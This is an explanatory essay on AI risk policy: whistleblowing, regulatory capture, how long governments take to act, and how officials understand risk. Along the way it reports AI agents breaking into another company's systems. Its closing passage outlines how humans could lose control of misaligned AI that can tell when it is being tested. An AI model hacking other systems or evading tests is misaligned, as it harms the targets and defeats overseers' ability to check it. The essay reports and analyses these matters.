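On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

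Coxon was mostly addressing other researchers. He urged them to "call for different conditions" and suggested agreements between companies on the pace of development or a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

Coxon was warning about the future more than exposing misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. He also said that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He was worried about a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and admitted that the company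 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making such a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before they received any shares. By leaving, he gave up a stake in a company that was about to go public. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

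Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI, but her party's House leaders showed no urgency. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker also thought it would be "a waste" for their staff to spend time learning about AI if a select committee could do it. A public warning can therefore prompt legislators to act even if neither they nor their staff study the argument.

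New York City's council went further than Congress and invited Coxon to testify, less than four weeks after he resigned. Under questioning on 5 October, he said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI* (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that the council could subpoena them. Legislators heard both sides at the same hearing, though the federal and state governments hold most of the power to regulate AI.

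Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of the worst outcome. OpenAI's head of policy development, Morgan Dwyer, answered "I don't know" and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. She gave the council no figure to check later and did not explain why a company would keep building something when it could not measure the risk and considered it unacceptable.

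Insiders who disclose more than Coxon did may lose their jobs. OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Dwyer told the council that she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns. Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines that result from their reports. That could help someone who exposes an offence, but not an employee who, like Coxon, thinks a legal project is too dangerous.

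### Whose advice to trust

Critics of the AI industry often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and that it mainly serves them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. The interviews help identify possible routes to capture, but they record what experts suspect and do not measure how often companies succeed.

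Companies that capture AI policy may push for weak rules, or for strict ones that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Vice President JD Vance had the second in mind when he said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". But if officials treat both opposition to rules and support for them as signs of capture, they could not count any company's advice as honest.

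Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), argue that people allege capture too readily. They want evidence that policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry intended and acted to cause that shift. The counts of ministers' meetings do not meet that standard, because they show access but not its effect.

The best evidence that access affects policy comes from the White House. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes how officials spent months on an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In May 2026 David Sacks, the co-chair of PCAST, reportedly persuaded Trump to drop it in a last-minute call. Trump later signed a weaker version. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March. While he held it, the government ethics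 office required his firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI investments.

In August Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk separately told Trump that they opposed an industry-funded body to set AI safety standards, and he did not approve it. Huang has also given money towards Trump's new White House ballroom. But Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed the body and many other executives supported it, so Trump would have sided with part of the industry either way. Opponents feared that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The episode shows that a few executives can stop a policy, but it is harder to say which outcome would have served the public better.

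Some of Trump's aides have had to learn about AI on the job and have questioned people in the industry about how it works. They had few alternatives, because companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does. But officials risk also picking up the companies' views on what is feasible and what would cost too much.

Campaigners don't sell AI, but they still choose which facts to present. García Martínez tells other advocates not to lie and to be open about how certain they are. Yet she presents it as settled that nobody can develop superintelligence safely, which many AI researchers dispute. A parliamentarian who reads the names on the 2023 statement should also ask which prominent scientists refused to sign, and why. Campaigners often depend on other people's research, so several briefings may rest on the same few experiments.

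Academics have less reason to favour either side, although some take money from AI companies. Their main weakness is limited access to officials and to unreleased models. They have to wait for an official to consult them, or submit evidence alongside many others when a committee invites it. A House of Lords committee on AI received 223 written submissions in 2017 and 2018.

An official can avoid some of this problem by looking for statements that go against the speaker's own interest. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked another company deserves more trust than its assurance that staff can safely raise concerns. A campaigner for a ban is more believable when conceding that today's models are not an extinction threat. For other statements, the official needs a second adviser who has an interest in disagreeing with the first.

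### What disclosure rules miss

British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outsiders every three months, but the lists come out late. The Cabinet Office (2026) published its ministers' meetings for January to March on 25 June, so a meeting in early January went unpublished for more than five months.

Political advisers don't have to publish their meetings with companies. Varun Chandra, business adviser to the former prime minister Keir Starmer, discussed AI and regulation with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and three other technology companies over 12 months. Confirming the meetings took a year of freedom of information requests, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. When the Guardian asked for all his other outside meetings, the Cabinet Office called the request "vexatious".

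The UK's lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, who do much of the lobbying. MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, so ControlAI's briefings are public knowledge largely because its staff chose to write about them. Scotland's register also covers companies' own lobbyists and meetings with ordinary members of its parliament. In the United States, lobbyists report their clients, the subjects they worked on and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted, but they don't have to name the officials they met.

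Other rules cover officials who later work for the companies. Spotlight on Corruption found that 38 ministers, senior civil servants and political advisers took jobs at companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*. Nine came from the department that leads on AI. Rishi Sunak, who set up the government's AI testing institute when he was prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) reported that the committee that vetted such jobs warned that he might offer "unfair access and influence" and barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic. Sunak said he would give the earnings to charity.

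A lobbying ban applies only after ministers leave office, so it doesn't stop a serving minister from going easy on a company in the hope of working there later. Even a complete list of meetings would give only names, dates and a few words on the subject. It would show that a minister had discussed AI safety with Google, but not what Google's staff said about the risk or whether anyone else had checked their claims.

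## When governments ask, and when it is too late

Even excellent advice is useless if it comes too late for action to help. The dates of warnings, meetings and decisions show how long a government took to ask for advice and then to act.

### Why the timing goes wrong

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described one cause, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can steer it cheaply but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in it and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, planners in 1900 could have laid out cities with fewer roads, but they had little reason to expect smog and traffic jams.

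Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for proof may take too long, but that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. This evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's problem, which is that control gets harder with time, because a government can face the dilemma even if it keeps all its powers. In early March 2020, for example, British ministers could have closed the pubs at any time, but they didn't know how many people had the virus.

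In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. He called these moments "policy windows". A disaster or an election can open a window, which usually closes soon afterwards. Strong evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to open one.

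These accounts support different remedies. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The evidence dilemma is a reason to fund better measurement early. If Kingdon is right, experts should have a proposal ready before anyone asks for it.

### Einstein's letter, 1939 to 1942

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in December 1938. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the US Navy and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to brief its representatives. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Navy expressed interest and asked for further news, but the briefing had no other result.

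Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist from Hungary, then enlisted Albert Einstein, whose name a president would recognise. Einstein's letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany might be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt, presented it to him on 11 October, 70 days later. The US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe, where war had broken out. In other accounts, Sachs held the letter back until he could get the president's full attention.

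Roosevelt then acted quickly. He had set up a committee by 19 October, and it met two days later. The chairman was Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the government's standards laboratory, and the other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, the committee released its first money, $6,000 for Fermi's team, in February 1940. In April it decided to continue on a small scale, a step or two at a time. A reorganisation that summer added five scientists but barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which excluded the people who had raised the alarm.

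Meanwhile, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium. Most people had assumed it would take tons. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and sent its findings to Briggs, who locked them in a safe. His committee members learned of them when Mark Oliphant, a physicist based in Britain, flew to the United States in August to find out why nobody had replied.

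Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research and could see the president in person, briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether an atomic bomb could work and what it would cost, but not to start production. On 27 November Bush sent Roosevelt a scientific committee's estimate that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates Roosevelt's approval to 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

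Most of the delay therefore came after the government had asked for advice. Roosevelt had a committee within 11 weeks of the letter but took another 27 months to approve the bomb. The small budget was defensible in 1939, when the physics was so uncertain. It is much harder to defend the months in 1941 when the best available calculation sat in a safe. Pearl Harbor brought money and urgency, but Bush had used a forecast to win the president's backing for research two months earlier.

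### Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1976

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with bacterial genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg stopped the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

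By the summer of 1973 another team had put working antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and its president turned to Berg, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. On 26 July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause some of the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two kinds of experiment to be paused: giving bacteria a type of resistance they did not already have, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

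The British research authorities set up a review within a month. According to Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, its January 1975 report concluded that the work should continue under strict safeguards and a code of practice, and that legal controls would be "unreasonably difficult". A second working party began drafting the code that August. A year later its report was still at the printer's, according to Hansard (1976).

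The pause gave scientists time to organise a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers did not seek official government representatives. Participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if containment was adequate.

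The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, the strictest of which included airlocks and showers. They also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

About three years passed between the first collective warning and the guidelines, slightly longer than Roosevelt took to approve the bomb. But this delay was much less dangerous, because scientists stopped the most worrying experiments while they worked out the rules. They didn't have to wait for a government, because the people who foresaw the hazard were also running the experiments.

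Other fields may find this hard to copy. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the model would work for later disputes, partly because economic interests were now involved. The scientists of 1975 acted before anyone had built an industry on the technique, and most depended on grants that the NIH could withhold. AI companies have investors and don't depend on government research grants. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government for tools to slow the work down and did not stop it themselves.

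Asilomar also had a narrow agenda. Critics complained that it left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg replied that these were still far off and that the scientists had to deal first with the experiments they were about to run. That was reasonable, but it shows that experts who start a discussion also decide which dangers it covers.

### Britain, January to March 2020

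China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. SAGE, the British government's emergency science group, first met to discuss them on 22 January 2020. The ministerial emergency committee, COBR, met two days later, but Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting until 2 March.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that merely slowing the virus could leave hospitals overwhelmed. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and told households where anyone had symptoms to stay at home. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

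The government therefore took 22 days to ask its scientists and another 61 days to impose a lockdown. It had good evidence only in the last ten days of that time. Asking early was of limited use because the advisers had little data and ministers felt safe. The inquiry found that limited testing and poor surveillance had hidden the spread of the virus, and that the health department had given misleading assurances. Many people in government also believed that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic.

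In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that the response had been "too little, too late" and that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It cited modelling that suggested this would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure matches a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who estimated that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

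The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit had already criticised that model in 2021 for letting the rate of transmission change direction only on selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. They rebuilt it to estimate from the data when transmission changed, and found that infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date.

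This is a serious objection to the figure of 23,000, but a weaker objection to the finding that the government acted too late. If the advice of 16 March was already bringing infections down, giving it sooner would also have saved lives, because infections had been doubling every few days. The inquiry itself suggested that earlier advisory measures might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The dispute is more about which measures the government should have taken than about whether it should have acted sooner.

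### AI, 2023 to 2026

The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI appeared on 30 May 2023. Five months later, on 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

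Governments moved faster after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal demands for information 39 days later. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. By 4 October, 75 days after the disclosure, senators had held a private briefing and a public hearing, and President Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force.

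| Case | Warning | Request for advice | Decision | Warning to request | Request to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, US | Einstein's letter, 2 August 1939 | Uranium committee, by 19 October 1939 | Roosevelt's approval, 19 January 1942 | 11 weeks | 27 months |
| Recombinant DNA, US | Scientists' conference, summer 1973 | Academy's request to Berg, by April 1974 | NIH guidelines, July 1976 (pause from July 1974) | Under a year | Over two years |
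| COVID-19, UK | China's report, 31 December 2019 | First SAGE meeting, 22 January 2020 | Lockdown, 23 March 2020 | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| AI, UK | Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023 | No binding limits on developing advanced models apparent by early December 2026 | 5 months | Over three years so far |

These gaps depend on which warning counts as the first. Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, and researchers were writing about AI catastrophe long before 2023.

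In all of these cases, governments responded to forecasts mostly with studies, committees and small budgets. They made larger commitments after something had happened. This can be rational, because an event can also be evidence. The Hugging Face breach showed that AI agents could do something many people had considered hypothetical, so officials had good reason to ask new questions.

Coxon's resignation is a better test because it added very little new evidence. His forecast resembled ones that researchers had published for years, yet it prompted calls for action in Congress within days. Kingdon's theory explains this better than the evidence dilemma does, because attention had changed far more than the evidence. The Bletchley summit followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which had harmed few people but let politicians try the technology for themselves.

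The European Union is a partial exception. In 2024 it adopted duties for developers of the most powerful models, before any accident like the one at Hugging Face. Governments can therefore legislate in response to a forecast, though the EU could add these duties to an AI bill it was already negotiating.

Events also influence which questions governments ask. After the breach, the Super Intelligence Force concentrated on cyberattacks and incident reports. An engineered pathogen would require different safeguards, and a government that prepares for one only after an event may be too late.

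### Arranging to ask earlier

Horizon scanning is a regular search for developments that could matter in five or ten years. Experts can do this reasonably well. In 2009 William Sutherland of Cambridge University and colleagues picked 15 emerging issues for nature conservation. When they checked a decade later, five, including microplastics, had become important worldwide, and six had had moderate effects. Getting governments to use the results is harder. In 2014 a House of Commons committee examined the British government's new horizon-scanning programme and found little evidence that it had affected policy.

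A national risk register ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, so that departments have to plan for the worst ones. Britain has published one since 2008, and it has consistently ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks. But the register treated pandemic influenza separately from new infectious diseases, and the 2017 edition suggested that an outbreak of a new disease might kill up to 100 people. Heather Hallett, who chairs the COVID-19 inquiry, concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A register can draw attention to the right subject and still give officials false confidence about the details. The 2023 edition listed AI as a "chronic" risk, a category it did not score for likelihood and impact as it did sudden emergencies.

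Officials can also agree in advance on a measurement that will trigger a particular action. They can then argue about the threshold while they are calm, and they have less room to delay later. England's February 2021 plan for leaving lockdown made each step depend on four tests, including that new variants had not changed the risks. When the Delta variant spread, the government postponed the last step by four weeks. The inquiry credits all four UK governments with delaying planned relaxations to give more people time to get vaccinated.

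AI companies have used a similar trigger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This trigger is a practical answer to the evidence dilemma because it didn't require proof of danger. But the companies wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and could change either. A government that wants to rely on such a trigger needs its own access to the measurements.

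A trigger also responds late if the thing it measures lags behind the danger. Hospital admissions, for example, show how many people caught a virus a week or more ago. If people have to vote on whether the threshold has been crossed, disagreement can add to the delay. The World Health Organization's emergency committee was split over the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020, and the organisation did not declare an international emergency until a week later.

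A standing panel saves the time it takes to find experts. Britain already had one for new respiratory viruses, NERVTAG, which discussed the Covid-19 outbreak on 13 January 2020, nine days before SAGE did. Officials still assessed the risk to the British public as "very low" at that point, so the early start gained little. Standing panels may be more useful for correcting existing rules. The NIH's standing committee on recombinant DNA revised the 1976 guidelines as researchers gained experience. The EU's scientific panel on AI was meant to provide early warning, but the Commission took too long to appoint it.

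These devices seem better at getting a subject noticed than at getting a government to act. Triggers seem most likely to do both, but the evidence is a few examples, and nobody knows how many agreed triggers officials have quietly ignored.

### The case against acting early

The fastest decision of this kind was a response to a false alarm. In February 1976 a strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists thought it resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met leading experts, including the vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported vaccinating the country. He then offered to hear any doubts in private, but nobody came forward. He announced the vaccination programme that day, about six weeks after laboratories had identified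 the virus.

More than 40 million Americans had the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 of them. The government stopped the programme in December, and the head of the federal disease control agency lost his job.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the government in 1978. They criticised officials for treating making and using the vaccine as a single decision. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Officials also had not decided what evidence would make them reconsider. Ford had consulted experts early and invited dissent, so the failure was mostly in the question he asked them.

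Rules written early can also fit the wrong technology. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified systems by their intended use and included no special duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add rules for these models, including a threshold for systemic risk based on the computing power used in training. But Bengio and colleagues explain that developers now also improve models by using more computing power when the models generate answers. A training threshold does not count that computing power, though the Commission can revise the threshold, which limits the problem.

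False alarms also damage experts' credibility. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. A precaution can be justified even if the danger turns out not to be real. If a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would kill millions, a precaution with few drawbacks may be well worth taking, even though 19 out of 20 such precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. Experts can protect their credibility by stating the probability at the start.

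The fears at Asilomar were also mostly unfounded. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) call them "greatly overstated". According to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 2004 without any documented hazard to public health. But the precautions caused only a short delay and some inconvenience, and the NIH relaxed them as the evidence came in.

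Nobody could undo the response to Einstein's letter in the same way. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. By then the United States had used two atomic bombs on Japan, and the Soviet Union was building its own.

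## What an official would need to understand about a risk

Officials can consult experts in good time and still misunderstand the advice. In 1976, for example, President Ford's officials treated the decision to make a swine flu vaccine and the decision to use it as one. A person can know many facts about a risk and use the right terms without understanding the essentials: how the harm arises, why ordinary safeguards may fail, and when action stops being useful.

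### Facts, words and structure

People can know the figures for a risk and still misjudge it. *Interpreting time-series COVID data* (Harman, Weinhardt and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with doctors at a training course on breast cancer screening. Researchers told the doctors how common the cancer was, how often the test detected it and how often it gave a false alarm. The doctors then had to choose from four answers how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. Only 21% chose the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

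These doctors had all the facts and used the vocabulary at work, but most of them could not combine the facts correctly. In a typical version of the problem, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer and the test finds nine of them. It also comes back positive for about 89 of the 990 healthy women. So only nine of the 98 women who test positive, or about one in 11, have cancer. Doctors do much better when they see the numbers as counts of women, as here, rather than as percentages.

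A useful rule is that an official needs to know a fact about a risk if getting it wrong would change the decision. A health minister needs to know how long people take to fall seriously ill after catching a virus, but doesn't need to know, as a specialist would, which protein the virus uses to enter a cell.

### The mental models method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the "mental models" method to find out which parts of a risk people have misunderstood. A mental model is the set of ideas a person uses to work out how a hazard behaves. *Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, describes the method in full.

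The researchers first draw an expert model, usually as an influence diagram. Each factor that affects the outcome is a point on the diagram, and an arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change a prediction of the other. In a diagram of an epidemic, for example, one arrow would run from the number of contacts between people to the number of infections, and another from infections to hospital admissions.

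They then interview people from the intended audience with open questions, such as "Tell me about radon", and follow up on whatever the person mentions. The questions are open because a specific one can give away the answer. If an interviewer asks whether ventilation helps, someone who has never thought about it will probably say yes.

Next, the researchers compare each interview with the expert model, looking for missing links, mistaken links and beliefs the experts had not considered. Interviewing enough people to show how common each belief is would take too long, so the researchers give a larger group a questionnaire about the beliefs they have found. If they wrote the questionnaire first, they would ask only about mistakes they had already imagined. Finally, they write an explanation that addresses the mistakes and test it on readers.

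*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Baruch Fischhoff and Kara Morgan, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within days, so a house becomes safe soon after the owner stops more gas from building up. In interviews, however, people assumed that it contaminated a house for years, like toxic waste. Someone who believes this may know that radon causes cancer and still see no point in testing for it, because they think nothing can be done.

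In the second example, the experts' diagram was wrong because it left out customers. Food safety specialists in Kenya wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant, but the farmers refused. Interviews showed that shoppers didn't want to buy the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. An official whose account differs from the experts' model may also know something they don't, such as how a police force or a parliament will react to an order.

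If the source for the expert model is wrong or incomplete, the model will be too. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* based its expert model on the Norwegian public health institute's web pages from early 2021 and compared it with what members of the public said about COVID-19. The study also recorded topics that the web pages did not cover, but a participant who rightly disagreed with the institute could still have looked mistaken.

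Most advice to governments skips all of this. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) says that communicators typically ask technical experts what people should hear, then pass the draft for approval to colleagues who may know very little about what the audience already believes. A ministerial briefing that several specialists have approved can fail in the same way, because none of them has checked what the minister understood from it.

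### An epidemic that doubles every three days

A simple epidemic illustrates a core structure. Suppose that infections double every three days, an estimate for COVID-19 that *Is my visualization better than yours?* cites. Suppose also that one in 100 infected people needs hospital care and is admitted 21 days after infection. The country's hospitals can admit 100 new patients a day, and today they admitted one.

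That patient was one of 100 people who caught the virus on the same day three weeks ago. Daily infections have since doubled seven times (21 ÷ 3 = 7), so 100 × 2⁷ = 12,800 people caught it today. In three weeks, 128 of them will need a hospital bed on the same day, and hospitals will have room for only 100. This will happen even if nobody infects anyone else from now on. To keep admissions within capacity, the government would have had to stop the spread before admissions reached 1/128, or about 0.8%, of capacity.

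In this example, the harm comes from infections that keep doubling. The ordinary safeguard is to act when hospitals start to fill, but it fails because admissions reflect infections from three weeks earlier. Once admissions pass 0.8% of capacity, no government action against the spread can keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, though acting will still save many lives.

In general, admissions will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the delay between infection and admission and D is the doubling time. A delay of 21 days is fairly long. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* simulated the effect of a measure that stopped all spread. Severe infections peaked about nine days after the measure, and critical ones after about 15 days. If the measure was only 70% effective, the peaks came after about 17 and 30 days. With a 15-day delay, admissions would double five times, a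 32-fold rise, so the government could wait until they reached about 3% of capacity.

The formula also assumes that infections kept doubling at the same rate until today. The rise would be smaller if people had begun to stay at home, as Wood and Wit argued they had in Britain in March 2020. But real measures never stop all spread at once, which makes the rise larger. An official needs to know that the answer depends on the delay and the doubling time, and to ask for both, but doesn't need to remember the number 128.

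An official could be told that admissions are at 1% of capacity and asked how long the government has left to stop the spread. This would reveal more than asking for the doubling time, which would test only whether they know a fact.

| Answer | What the official has probably seen |
|---|---|
| "Months. The hospitals have plenty of room." | Neither the doubling nor the delay |
| "About 20 days." | The doubling but not the delay |
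| "No time. It is already too late to keep admissions within capacity." | Both |

The middle answer is wrong, though part of the reasoning behind it is right. If the government does nothing, admissions will grow 100-fold in about 6.6 doublings, so hospitals will fill up in about 20 days. But measures take 21 days to affect admissions, so the government needed to act about a day ago.

Another good question is whether admissions will rise or fall next week if everyone stays at home from today. They will keep rising, and an official who expects them to fall may decide after a week that the measures have failed and lift them. Changing the numbers also helps, because someone who has memorised the first example will not be able to work out the new answer. If the doubling time is seven days instead of three, 21 days allow only three doublings, an eightfold rise, so the last safe moment comes at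 12.5% of capacity.

### Why educated people get such problems wrong

An official with a good degree could easily fail these questions. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus. Nearly all could read the graph, since 96% found the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most people left.

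The students then had to say when the most people were in the store. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. Only 44% got this right, and only 31% saw that the store was emptiest at the end. The students didn't need to calculate anything beyond judging which of two areas on the graph was larger.

The most common wrong answer to the first question, which 29% gave, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The students had assumed that the total rises and falls with the flow into it. Cronin and colleagues call this the "correlation heuristic". It is like thinking that a bath starts to empty as soon as someone turns the tap down a little.

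People make the same mistake about epidemics. Harman and colleagues showed 551 young adults in the United States and Canada nine weeks of simulated COVID-19 data. New cases peaked in week 3, but the number of people ill at once peaked in week 4, when the risk of meeting an infected person was highest. More than 60% of participants who saw a graph of only new and resolved cases reported less concern in week 4 than in week 3. Another group also saw active cases on the graph, with a table of the figures, and their willingness to take precautions did not drop between those weeks.

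People also misjudge the delay between a cause and its effects. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested graduate students at MIT on how carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The amount keeps rising as long as people emit more than natural processes remove, even if emissions are falling. Most participants thought it would rise and fall with emissions. In their earlier work, *Public Understanding of Global Warming*, many participants also believed that temperatures would start to fall as soon as emissions did. People who believe this can worry about the climate and still think it is safe to wait, because they expect they can stop the damage whenever it becomes serious.

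Rapid doubling is also hard to imagine. In March 2020 Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss university students, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day. The students estimated how many infections would be prevented in 30 days if precautions cut daily growth to 9%. Their median answer was 8,600, but the correct answer was about 986,000. More mathematical training may not correct this error, because *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that people with advanced training in mathematics also underestimate such growth.

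Small changes in wording made a large difference to people's answers. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling time, the median answer rose to 82,000, which was still far too low. When they asked how much time the country would gain before it reached a million infections, the median answer was 50 days, which is correct. So an adviser who wants a minister to see the value of acting early should probably talk about days gained.

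It is unclear how fundamental people's difficulty with accumulation is. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment in which about 80% of 277 people, of varied ages and professions, solved accumulation problems described only in words. Cronin and colleagues had found that people still failed when given simpler graphs, other displays or more familiar settings. The findings may be compatible if a description in words prompts people to compare inflow with outflow, a step they overlook when reading a graph.

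One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that an official doesn't understand, and it is fairer to ask about the same structure in two or three ways. However, officials often get their information from graphs, so a minister who understands accumulation in conversation but misreads the chart at a briefing may still make the wrong decision.

### How people might lose control of AI

Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control over AI only where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Researchers who consider this likely usually rely on a chain of claims like this one:

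1. Developers train AI behaviour instead of programming it, so they can't be sure what a system has learned.
2. A system may therefore be "misaligned" and pursue something its developers did not intend.
3. Checking gets harder as capability grows, because people can no longer follow the system's work and the system can tell when they are testing it.
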